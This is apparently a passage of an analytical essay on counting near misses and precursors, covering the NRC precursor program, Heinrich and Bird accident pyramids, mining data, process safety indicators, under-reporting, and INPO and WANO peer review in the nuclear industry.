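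Some of the industry's complaints were clearly right. The owner of the La Crosse plant showed that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the study for the NRC, had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed that one of the plant's scores should fall from 0.018 to 0.00012.

After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range to $1.3$ to $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The risk models published by then averaged about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, so the precursor estimate was still 4 to 12 times higher. Minogue considered the two consistent if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, on the assumption that plants had fixed the causes. This test is generous because serious accidents usually lead to repairs, and anyone who removes each accident afterwards but keeps all the uneventful years will always find a low frequency. The repairs are a good reason to expect fewer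 repeats of those three events, but they have much less bearing on accidents nobody has thought of yet.

The next study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, described 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981. Sattison gives the resulting frequency as $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor-year, a large apparent improvement on the $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ for the earlier period. But precursors were about as common per reactor-year as before, which implies that the new study covered only about 150 reactor-years. Even at the old frequency, a period that short had about a 70% chance of passing without an accident. Plants had made real changes after Three Mile Island, and Oak Ridge concluded that risk had fallen, though not every decrease in the failure rates was statistically significant. The reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no average frequency, only the number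 of precursors in each range of scores.

### Why ranking works better than estimating frequency

Minogue ranked three uses of precursor analysis by reliability. The most reliable is picking out the important events from thousands of reports. The second is finding accident paths that risk models omit or describe poorly. The least reliable is estimating the frequency of core damage.

Later steps in an event tree depend less on observation and more on calculation. Plants lose grid power often enough for analysts to count the cases. Failures of a whole safety system are much rarer, and the 1982 study derived the failure probability of backup feedwater from only eight events. For the last steps before core damage, analysts had almost nothing to count and had to extrapolate. The errors from each step multiply into the final frequency.

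A ranking is less sensitive to these errors, because the order stays the same if every score is five times too high. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) found the scores reasonable for ranking and called the frequency a "semi-quantitative indicator" of the industry's past performance. The reviewers worked for the company that had done much of the original study, but they formed a separate team. An error that affects only one plant, as at La Crosse, can still distort the ranking. Another NRC office warned that the chance of a safety system being unavailable could differ tenfold between plants, so a few bad plants might dominate the average.

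The program's official aims now match this assessment. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1999) gives the program's primary objective as to identify, document and rank the most significant events, and the NRC still describes it that way.

### Evidence for and against the risk model

The best-tested parts of a risk model are the failure rates of individual components. For example, Idaho National Laboratory studies emergency power systems and distinguishes between diesel generators that fail to start, fail to take up their load, and fail while running. Plants test these generators regularly, so there are many attempts from which to calculate failure rates.

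Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their failure rates agreed with those in the Reactor Safety Study to within a factor of 10, which they considered reasonable. This agreement is good evidence for single branches of the event tree but much weaker evidence for a whole path, since a path with three such branches could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 if all the errors went the same way. Predictions for whole systems could also be wrong. Basin and colleagues noticed, according to Minogue, that more than half of the reports behind the failure rate for backup feedwater came from Westinghouse plants whose systems the NRC had ranked as rather reliable.

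Precursors can be used to test whether the risk model includes the right paths to an accident. The Rancho Seco incident overcooled the reactor, and Minogue thought it arguably belonged to a class of accident that no risk model had covered, although the NRC had a research program on the danger at the time. The eight highest-scoring precursors of 1980 and 1981 all fitted known classes, though some involved unusual failures. More recently, Hunter reported that the precursors of the past decade had revealed no new ways for components to fail. These results are some evidence that the model is not badly incomplete, since precursors should otherwise keep revealing paths it lacks. But the classes are broad, and analysts add to the model after each surprise, so it is bound to fit old events better than new ones.

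Operators' actions are harder to model than equipment failures. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and operators cut the flow of cooling water because they misunderstood what was happening. A risk model could easily include the failed valve and the loss of cooling, but models of the time had no good way to represent operators whose actions made things worse. According to the National Academy of Engineering volume, few, if any, reactor engineers would have believed beforehand that operators could make these mistakes.

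The 1982 scores may reflect the same blind spot. Minogue's list of the 52 most serious precursors includes relief valves that stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977 and at Three Mile Island in March 1978, a year before the accident. Both are near the bottom of the list, with scores of about 1 in 1,000. If that had been the true chance, an accident of this kind so soon afterwards would have been very unlikely. It seems more likely that the scores were too low for crews who did not yet know how to recognize the fault, though a single accident can't prove it. Human error played a part in about 38% of the 52 events. As INPO argued, operators also rescue plants in ways that no model includes, so leaving out human actions can bias a score in either direction.

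The most direct test is to compare the models with actual accidents, but there have been too few accidents for a precise answer. The American record gives a frequency of 26 per 100,000 reactor-years, very close to the 1983 average for risk models. But the uncertainty range runs from 1 to 80, so the models could have been 30 times too high or almost 3 times too low and still have been compatible with the record. Lower estimates are even harder to check. If a model puts the frequency at 1 per 100,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 95 reactors would need about a thousand years to produce one expected accident.

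Siu and colleagues report that after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, critics complained that risk models' estimates of accident frequency were far below the frequency implied by the world's accidents, and that the models had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, was concerned that the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what the models are.

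Apostolakis's point about the statistics is reasonable. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as three accidents by site but five by reactor, and Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones. The second complaint is harder to dismiss, even though a risk model doesn't forecast individual accidents and station blackout was a familiar accident path long before 2011. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled many safeguards at several reactors. A model that omits such a shared cause can give even a familiar path far too low a probability.

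### What ten years of precursors can show

Sattison warns against drawing overall risk trends from the program's reports because the selection rules and models changed so much. The effect of these changes may be large. By his count, the program recorded 55 precursors with scores of 1 in 10,000 or higher from 1987 to 1993, about eight a year, but only six from 1994 to 1997, or 1.5 a year, with the new plant-specific models. From 2015 to 2024 there were only two. Plants have probably become safer, but we can't tell from these counts how much of the fall is due to changes in scoring.

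The past decade on its own is easier to interpret. Its 74 precursors are enough to detect a large change in how often precursors occur. If the rate had been constant, a split between the two halves of the decade as uneven as 46 to 28 would have had about a 5% chance of occurring. So the data are probably enough to detect a doubling from the first half to the second, but not a 20% rise.

The two important precursors account for 65% of the total risk but provide far less information. Two events in ten years are compatible with a true average rate anywhere from one event every 40 years to seven per decade. Even at a constant rate, there is a 50% chance that both would fall in the same half of the decade.

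Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for trends. Only precursors at boiling water reactors, one of the two American designs, showed a statistically significant change. They decreased, with a p-value of 0.05, right at the threshold. If the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result with no real trend anywhere would be 37%. The groups overlap, so the exact figure differs. The recent rise in diesel failures had a p-value of 0.2, which doesn't confirm a problem or rule one out.

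The decade's scores are no better as an estimate of accident frequency. By definition, each important precursor scored between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so all 74 scores must add up to between about 0.0003 and 0.003. Over roughly 950 reactor-years, that is 0.3 to 3 accidents per million reactor-years, while the lowest plausible figure from the American accident record is about 10 per million. The sum is so low mainly because the program discards everything under its thresholds, and because a ΔCDP includes only the risk that a fault adds to a plant's normal level. A plant with no precursors would therefore add nothing to the sum, even though it could still have an accident.

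## Counting near misses when there is no model of the system

Workplaces without a risk model usually count events by severity, and their safety staff expect serious accidents to become rarer when minor ones do.

### The pyramids of Heinrich and Bird

The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company. The company published *The Foundation of a Major Injury* in 1929, two years before Heinrich's better-known book, *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the top.

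The word "major" is misleading here. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of the book and found that Heinrich counted any injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner. Minor injuries were scratches and bruises that needed only first aid. Most major injuries were therefore not deaths or even broken bones. Manuele describes a safety director who thought the ratio was confirmed because the company had one death and 30 injuries with days off work in a year, but Heinrich would have counted all 31 cases as major.

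Nobody can check the numbers, because Heinrich's research files are missing. The description of the data also changed between editions without explanation. In the first edition the 330 accidents all had the same cause, in the second they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, added that the ratio came from a study of more than 5,000 cases. At that ratio, about 4,500 of the cases would have been accidents that injured nobody, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept files on so many.

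Frank Bird, a safety director at an American steelworks, produced the other well-known pyramid. Germain and Clark (2007), two of Bird's colleagues, describe a study of 90,000 incidents at the steelworks from 1959 to 1965. For each disabling injury, there were 100 minor injuries and 500 cases of property damage. Bird then moved to an insurance company and analyzed 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies in 21 industries. For each major injury, there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. According to the trade magazine ISHN, some of the incidents behind this ratio came from 4,000 hours of confidential interviews. Although the sample is large, the number of near misses may depend heavily on what people remembered and chose to mention.

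People use the pyramid to support three claims:

- The ratio of small to large accidents is fixed.
- Small and large accidents have the same causes.
- Reducing the number of small accidents will reduce the number of large ones in proportion.

Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a site's ratio might stay the same for years because the work doesn't change, then shift as soon as managers start preventing only the small accidents.

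### Is the ratio fixed?

Bird found 100 minor injuries per serious one in his study of the steelworks and 10 in his study of the 297 companies. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) collects more examples. British figures from the early 1990s show 126 accidents without injury for each reportable injury in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. The ratio also changes over time. In British labor surveys, minor injuries per major one rose from about 7 in 1990 to about 13 in 1995–96.

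Some of this variation comes from different definitions, but some must be real, because hazards differ in how often they kill. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give the worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt, although a fall from that height is usually fatal.

Heinrich called the ratio an estimate and was less dogmatic about it than many later users. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, argues that some modern critics attribute claims to Heinrich without good evidence. But the claim that the ratio is universal is false, whoever first made it.

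### Do small and large accidents have the same causes?

The best data on causes come from American mines, which must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to the government. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, list the ten most common causes for each level of severity from 2000 to 2012. The authors work at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute. This table shows five of the causes, with a dash where a cause was not in the top ten:

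| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage (such as trucks and conveyors) | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | – |
| Slips and falls | 9.8% | 24.7% | – |
| Roof falls | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | – | 33.7% | – |

A mining company that prevented every injury from handling material would eliminate a third of its injuries that lead to lost or restricted workdays, but hardly any of its deaths. However, the causes in the table are physical, and accidents that look different can still share an origin, such as poor training. Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found consistent causes across levels of severity, and another that found distinct ones.

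Martin and Black (2015), in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, describe a study of 1,028 cases from seven multinational companies, in industries from food service to ore mining. The researchers read an account of each case and judged whether a repeat could realistically kill someone or cause a life-altering injury. On average, 21% of the reported cases had this potential, ranging from 10% to 36% across the companies. Martin and Black give the example of two workers who each broke a foot. One stepped on a rock in a parking lot, and a forklift ran over the other's foot. The two injuries look identical in an injury log, but only the forklift accident could easily have been fatal.

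Cases with and without serious potential had very different causes. In a sample of 90 cases, 42% of those with serious potential and none of the others involved a breakdown in life-saving policies, which cover hazards such as work at heights and in confined spaces. Mistakes unrelated to these policies caused 74% of the cases without serious potential and 11% of those with it.

Some of this difference follows from the method. A fall from a roof has serious potential because of the height, and the life-saving policies also cover work at heights, so the two are bound to go together. The researchers also trained a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple questions, to tell the two groups apart. It classified 78% of cases correctly, but labeling every case as serious would have been right 70% of the time, because 319 of the 457 cases had serious potential. The study better supports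 a more modest claim, that many minor injuries come from hazards that are unlikely ever to kill anyone.

### Do fewer small accidents mean fewer large ones?

National statistics suggest that minor and serious accidents don't fall in proportion. Martin and Black report that over 15 years the American rate of recorded nonfatal injuries fell by 51%, while the rate of deaths at work fell by 25.5%. Manuele found a similar pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when the percentage fall in claims above $50,000 was about a fifth of that in claims below $2,000. These figures rule out a proportional link across the whole economy, but a weaker link is still possible, since serious accidents did become rarer.

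Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more accidents in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

They measured the link with odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event in one year multiplies the odds of a fatal accident in the next year by 1.10. (Fatal accidents are rare enough here that odds and probabilities are almost the same.)

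| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The adjustment accounts for hours worked at the mine and for the other three kinds of event. It makes a large difference because bigger mines have more accidents of every kind, including fatal ones. Yorio and Moore argue that it may also hide part of the real effect, because hours worked and injuries are correlated. The true effect is probably between the values in the two columns.

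Near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment, but ordinary injuries did not. This makes sense because the near misses in these records are events that could kill a miner. The law requires mines to report specific events, such as an unplanned roof fall, a hoist failure or a fire that lasts more than 30 minutes, even when nobody is hurt. The result therefore supports counting events with serious potential more than counting every small mishap. The narrow definition also means that the records don't form a pyramid. There were 772 deaths in the period, and for each death there were about 129 injuries with lost or restricted days but only 29 near misses.

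Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. They apparently divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply, and $1.08^{25}$ is about 6.8. The correct number is about 25 without the adjustment and about 16 with it. The data give no fixed ratio, as Yorio and Moore conclude.

Yorio and Moore found a clearer pattern when they grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted because of injuries. Compared with mines that had no such days, mines with more than 100 had 17.3 times the odds of a fatal accident in the next year, or 2.7 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines with 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds after the same adjustment, and mines with 1 to 16 days showed no significant difference. But the researchers chose the boundaries between the groups after trying several on the same data, which weakens the evidence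 for a pyramid.

Even the larger effects can't be used to predict deaths at a particular mine. Mines in the sample were active for about eight years on average, so a fatal accident happened in roughly 3 of every 1,000 mine-years. A mine with five times that risk would still have a better than 98% chance of no deaths in the next year. Like nuclear precursor scores, the counts are more useful for ranking, for instance when a company with many mines decides where to send its safety staff.

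Moore and colleagues go further and argue that efforts to reduce minor accidents should make deaths less likely, by an unknown amount, even if the two have different causes. The data don't establish this. A badly run mine may have many hand injuries and many deaths, so that hand injuries predict deaths well. If the managers buy better gloves, hand injuries will become rarer but the mine will still be badly run. Moore and colleagues suggest that safety campaigns improve a mine's whole culture, which is plausible, but neither study examined what happened when mines tried to reduce minor accidents.

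### How pooling two hazards can mislead

In this invented example, a factory counts two kinds of event, trips and gas leaks. One trip in 100,000 kills someone, and so does one leak in 1,000. Over five years the factory runs a campaign against trips and cuts its maintenance budget. Trips fall by half and leaks rise by half.

| | Events in year 1 | Events in year 5 | Expected fatal accidents in year 1 | Expected fatal accidents in year 5 |
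|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 900 | 450 | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| Gas leaks | 100 | 150 | 0.100 | 0.1500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 0.109 | 0.1545 |

The total number of events falls by 40%, but the risk of a fatal accident rises by 42%. Anyone who trusts the pyramid will expect that risk to fall by 40% too. The managers are unlikely to notice the mistake soon, because the factory would have a fatal accident about once every nine years at the old rate and once every six or seven years at the new one.

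Each hazard in the example has a fixed ratio of small to fatal accidents, so the error comes entirely from adding the hazards' counts. Keeping the counts separate would fix it, as would weighting each event by its chance of killing someone, which is roughly what the NRC does with its risk model. A company without a model can approximate this by having staff judge which events had serious potential. Martin and Black report that different raters agreed in more than 90% of cases when they followed written rules. Raters who agree could still be wrong, for example if they all overlook the same unfamiliar hazard.

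### Process safety

The oil and chemical industries distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had emphasized personal safety and greatly improved it, but had also taken the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which gave it false confidence. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries.

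Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because injuries and explosions have different causes. A corroding pipe or a faulty alarm usually injures nobody until it contributes to a disaster, so it does not raise the injury rate in the years before. Better handrails and safety shoes lower the injury rate but do not stop a pipe from corroding.

When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people, it had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day of work. Manuele quotes BP's own investigation, which attributed the explosion to a combination of mechanical failures, human judgments, engineering design and poor coordination between teams. A low injury count is weak evidence about any of these. The absence of an earlier explosion is also weak evidence of safety, because a rig with a 5% chance of exploding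 each year would have about a 70% chance of lasting seven years.

After Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, recommended a standard set of process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, responded with a standard that divides the indicators into four tiers. The current version is API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021).

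| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A large leak of flammable gas |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak of the same gas |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | An overdue equipment inspection |

API also draws its tiers as a pyramid, but leaves out injuries such as sprained ankles and strained backs, which are not precursors to an explosion. The events in its lower tiers are physically connected to those at the top. For example, a relief valve opens because the pressure has become dangerous, and if the valve had stuck, the vessel might have burst. Many Tier 3 events are therefore precursors.

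Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly, using common definitions. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, includes tables of how much of a substance must escape for a release to count. According to the CSB, the 2021 edition of the API standard also required companies to weight events by severity, which had been optional. With weighting, a major fire counts for more than a leak just over the threshold.

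Each company defines its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators and normally keeps them internal. A refinery can choose measures that suit its equipment, but outsiders cannot easily test whether those measures predict serious releases. The tiers are a clear improvement on injury rates, but the link between lower-tier indicators and serious releases still rests mostly on engineering judgment.

### When people stop reporting

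A count of near misses depends on people's willingness to report them as well as on how many happen. If $N$ events happen and people report a fraction $q$ of them, the recorded number is

$$R = Nq$$

Suppose the number of events rises by 20% while the fraction reported falls from 50% to 30%. The recorded number falls by 28%, and the site appears to have become safer. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Faults are harder to hide at American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, than at a construction firm, which may go months without seeing an inspector.

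Pressure for low numbers reduces $q$. A bonus for a low injury rate rewards a supervisor as much for persuading workers not to report injuries as for preventing them. An employer can also reduce the number of injuries that lead to days off by giving injured workers light duties. Rebbitt questions whether an injury with 6 days off work is less serious than one with 100 days of restricted work, and recommends tracking the ratio of restricted days to days off.

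Deaths are much harder to conceal than minor injuries, so comparing the two can expose under-reporting. Rebbitt cites research on American construction which found that places with lower injury rates tended to have higher death rates. More dangerous building sites are unlikely to cause fewer injuries, and other researchers Rebbitt cites blame poor reporting. Moore and colleagues also expect some under-reporting of minor events at mines, but little of deaths and more serious injuries.

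An accident ratio can help to find sites that under-report, even if it is useless as a universal law. Suppose contractors who do similar work for one company average 15 minor injuries per serious one, and one of them reports 4 serious injuries and 12 minor ones. If that contractor had the same ratio as the others and reported honestly, the chance of 4 or more serious injuries among 16 would be about 1.5%. This is a good reason to check the contractor's records, but it is not proof of concealment, because an auditor who checked 100 honest contractors of this size would expect to find one or two like it.

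A second, independent list gives a more direct estimate. Suppose a site's first-aid room treated 80 injuries in a year, the official log contains 50, and 40 appear in both. The log therefore contains half of the injuries treated in the first-aid room. If it also contains half of all the others, the true total is about $50 / 0.5 = 100$. The estimate will be too low if injuries missing from one list tend to be missing from the other, as is likely when workers hide an injury from both the nurse and the supervisor. Confidential interviews like Bird's can find some of these hidden injuries.

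Near misses often have no second list. Rebbitt suggests comparing the number of near-miss reports with the number of injuries and cases of property damage at each site. A site with many injuries and few near-miss reports probably has a reporting problem. But once managers know that someone is watching this ratio, they can improve it by asking every worker for a report each month, and many of the reports will then describe minor hazards such as loose floor tiles. An auditor therefore has to read a sample of the reports and count how many describe something that could have killed someone.

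## Sharing operating experience across the nuclear industry

A near-miss report can help most at other sites where the same accident could happen. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced the same fault 18 months later. American utilities then set up an organization to pass on such lessons, and operators around the world did the same after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

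### Why the operators organized

Before 1979, American utilities mostly ran their nuclear plants with little contact with each other. Leaders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told a meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the idea for the institute arose in April and May 1979, within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission then told the industry to set and police its own standards. In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, Pate quotes the commission's finding that obeying government rules is not enough to guarantee safety.

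The utilities founded INPO that December. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires*, its two goals were to collect and analyze operating experience from every plant and send the results quickly to the others, and to evaluate safety standards and practices. The NRC's inquiry into the accident had called for both the industry and the NRC to study operating experience. The NRC responded with the ASP program, and INPO disputed the program's first estimate of accident frequency.

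The utilities had a strong commercial motive, because another serious accident anywhere could have ruined all of them. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO based on more than a hundred interviews, argues that they united partly against the threat posed by the industry's own unsafe plants. They also hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere that they were in the same position. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to it. WANO began by sharing reports of events. In 1991 it added peer reviews, in which staff from other plants inspect a member's plant. WANO modeled these reviews on INPO's, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*.

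### From one plant's report to all the others

Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators must report any event that meets its criteria, as its chief executive, Peter Prozesky, explained in *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (EPRI Journal, 2017). Staff then screen the reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency points out that a plant with a strong reporting culture produces more reports, and more varied ones, so it needs thresholds to pick out the important ones. In a hypothetical case, a corroded relay that made a diesel generator fail a test would deserve more attention if the same fault could disable the plant's second generator, or if several plants had reported it.

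Analysts next look for the main causes and decide what to send out. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes four kinds of notice:

| Notice | Contents | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant Operating Experience Report | Main causes of a serious event or a series of similar events, with recommendations | Carry out the recommendations |
| Significant Event Report | Detailed analysis of a serious event | Review the lessons and act on those that apply |
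| Just-in-Time Report | Briefing sheet on past problems with a particular task | Discuss it before starting the task |
| Hot Topic | Summary of a worsening trend or a specific event | Use it to assess their own plant |

If the relay led to a notice of the first kind, every plant would have to act on the recommendations, for example by inspecting its own relays. Each plant's next peer review team would check how well it had done so. WANO's *peer review* page gives the interval between reviews as four years, with a follow-up after two. A plant that ignored the notice could go two years before any reviewer found out, or four if the follow-up didn't cover it.

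WANO moves faster after a major accident. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) describes how members first had to take urgent action and report back. WANO then analyzed their responses and followed up, and peer review teams checked the work. Chief executives now also get a brief early notice of any newsworthy event.

### Why companies take part and respond

The fullest public account of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. As of 2010, INPO reviewed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and discussing its report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other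 utilities for that one review. Those from other utilities could also take good ideas back to their own plants.

INPO keeps its assessment results confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers see the full assessment. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. But it tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

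Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with others. At a yearly conference, INPO's president met the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1 and another 40 to 50% got a 2. Only seven to ten sites, or 10 to 15%, got a 3 or 4, so a poor grade was conspicuous. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

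Grades also affect the cost of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with top grades. No utility had left INPO by 2010. One that did would have to prove that it had equally good oversight, and the insurer's board would probably discuss dropping its coverage.

The NRC can order a plant to shut down, which INPO cannot do. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response and scheduled more inspections and meetings. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's plan to restart it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The National Commission treats this as the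 moment when INPO proved its influence. But the executives left at least three years after INPO's first reports, and only after the NRC had closed the plant.

Voluntary oversight can fail badly without a regulator behind it, and the National Commission gives two examples. The Securities and Exchange Commission let investment banks assess their own risks from 2004, then abandoned the program as a failure during the 2008 financial crisis. Also in 2008, a coal ash dam collapsed in Tennessee after electric utilities had adopted a voluntary plan for such waste and the government had stepped back from regulating it. Two selected failures can't show how often voluntary oversight works, but they support the commission's view that it should supplement regulation rather than replace it.

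INPO also had advantages that other industries lack. American nuclear plants are at fixed sites and use a small number of designs, so a lesson from one plant often applies to another. Oil companies use more varied technology, and an official who regulated offshore drilling warned that they might not want rivals' inspectors to see that technology.

### Did it work?

American plants improved enormously after 1979. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave the National Commission the main figures in August 2010, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports:

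| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a typical reactor, as a share of the maximum | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | Typically none |
| Workers' routine radiation exposure | | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

The gain in output is equivalent to about 100 more days a year at full power.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants replaced equipment and gained experience. Utilities had financial reasons to avoid shutdowns too. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so seven a year would cost about $70 million per reactor. Some of the gain may have come from catching up, because in the mid-1980s INPO found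 American plants lagging behind those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland.

Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, mentions a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model supports the idea that safety work also improves reliability. But it also lacked non-member companies for comparison, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Peach Bottom is better evidence that INPO changed what companies did. So are the cases in INPO's first 15 years when it persuaded companies to shut down a plant or delay its start until they had fixed a safety problem.

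The performance figures are also only indirect evidence about accidents. Each automatic shutdown puts some demand on safety equipment, so fewer of them should reduce risk. But most are routine and carry too little risk to count as precursors. The accident record is also inconclusive. Even at the rate of 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years in the risk models of 1983, the United States would have had about a 27% chance of no further accident in the roughly 4,400 reactor-years since 1979.

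I think the most reasonable conclusion is that INPO helped, by an amount that nobody has measured.

### Secrecy and uneven participation

Confidentiality makes INPO hard for outsiders to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused it of inspecting some plants with too little rigor, and asked whether an organization that depends on the industry's money can be impartial. In 1985 the Sillin report, a review the utilities themselves commissioned, recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. The industry rejected only that recommendation.

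Researchers also can't check whether plants with poor INPO grades went on to have more of the precursors that the NRC publishes, because INPO keeps its grades secret. If those plants did have more, the grades would be a proven leading indicator. INPO could allow this check by releasing grades that are ten or twenty years old, which would be unlikely to make today's staff less candid.

Newcomers can also lack access to shared experience. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that a database on pre-startup plant reviews is closed to companies that have not yet joined WANO, although a company building its first reactor probably has the most to learn from it.

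Some WANO members do not participate fully. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011) counted about 30 "silent" reactors that had reported no events, and 21 stations that were behind on peer reviews. Some silent reactors may have had nothing to report. If the average reactor had three reportable events a year, about 5% of reactors (22 out of 440) would have none in a given year by chance. A reactor that stays silent for several years is much more suspicious. Prozesky said in 2017 that WANO still occasionally saw silent reactors and worked with them to improve reporting.

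Felgate also found that 62% of the most important events of 2010 were related to experience the industry already had. This suggests that many plants received lessons but did not apply them. The share is not a failure rate, though, because it excludes events that plants prevented by heeding notices. It would also tend to rise as the record of past events grows, even if plants learned equally well each year.

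In the United States, the problem now is getting new companies to take part. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some of the others may join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before the NRC decided how to oversee very small reactors.

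The timing is awkward because the NRC is reducing its inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and says INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Nieh was on loan to INPO when he was nominated to the NRC in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

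INPO's inside knowledge is a good reason to respect its work, but its influence has always depended partly on the NRC. A company that stays outside INPO while the NRC inspects less will get less scrutiny from both.

### What Fukushima showed about WANO

Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of WANO when a tsunami caused the accident there in March 2011. A month later, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said that the industry had been overconfident. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reports his view that WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to operating plants but not to designing them. Safety reviews often assumed that only one reactor at a site would have an accident, but several did at Fukushima.

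WANO maintained that the accident was not its failure, but it admitted gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design. The distinction is not very convincing, because a peer review of how well a crew runs a plant can give the plant a good rating even if its sea wall is too low. The rating may then reassure people about a danger the reviewers did not examine.

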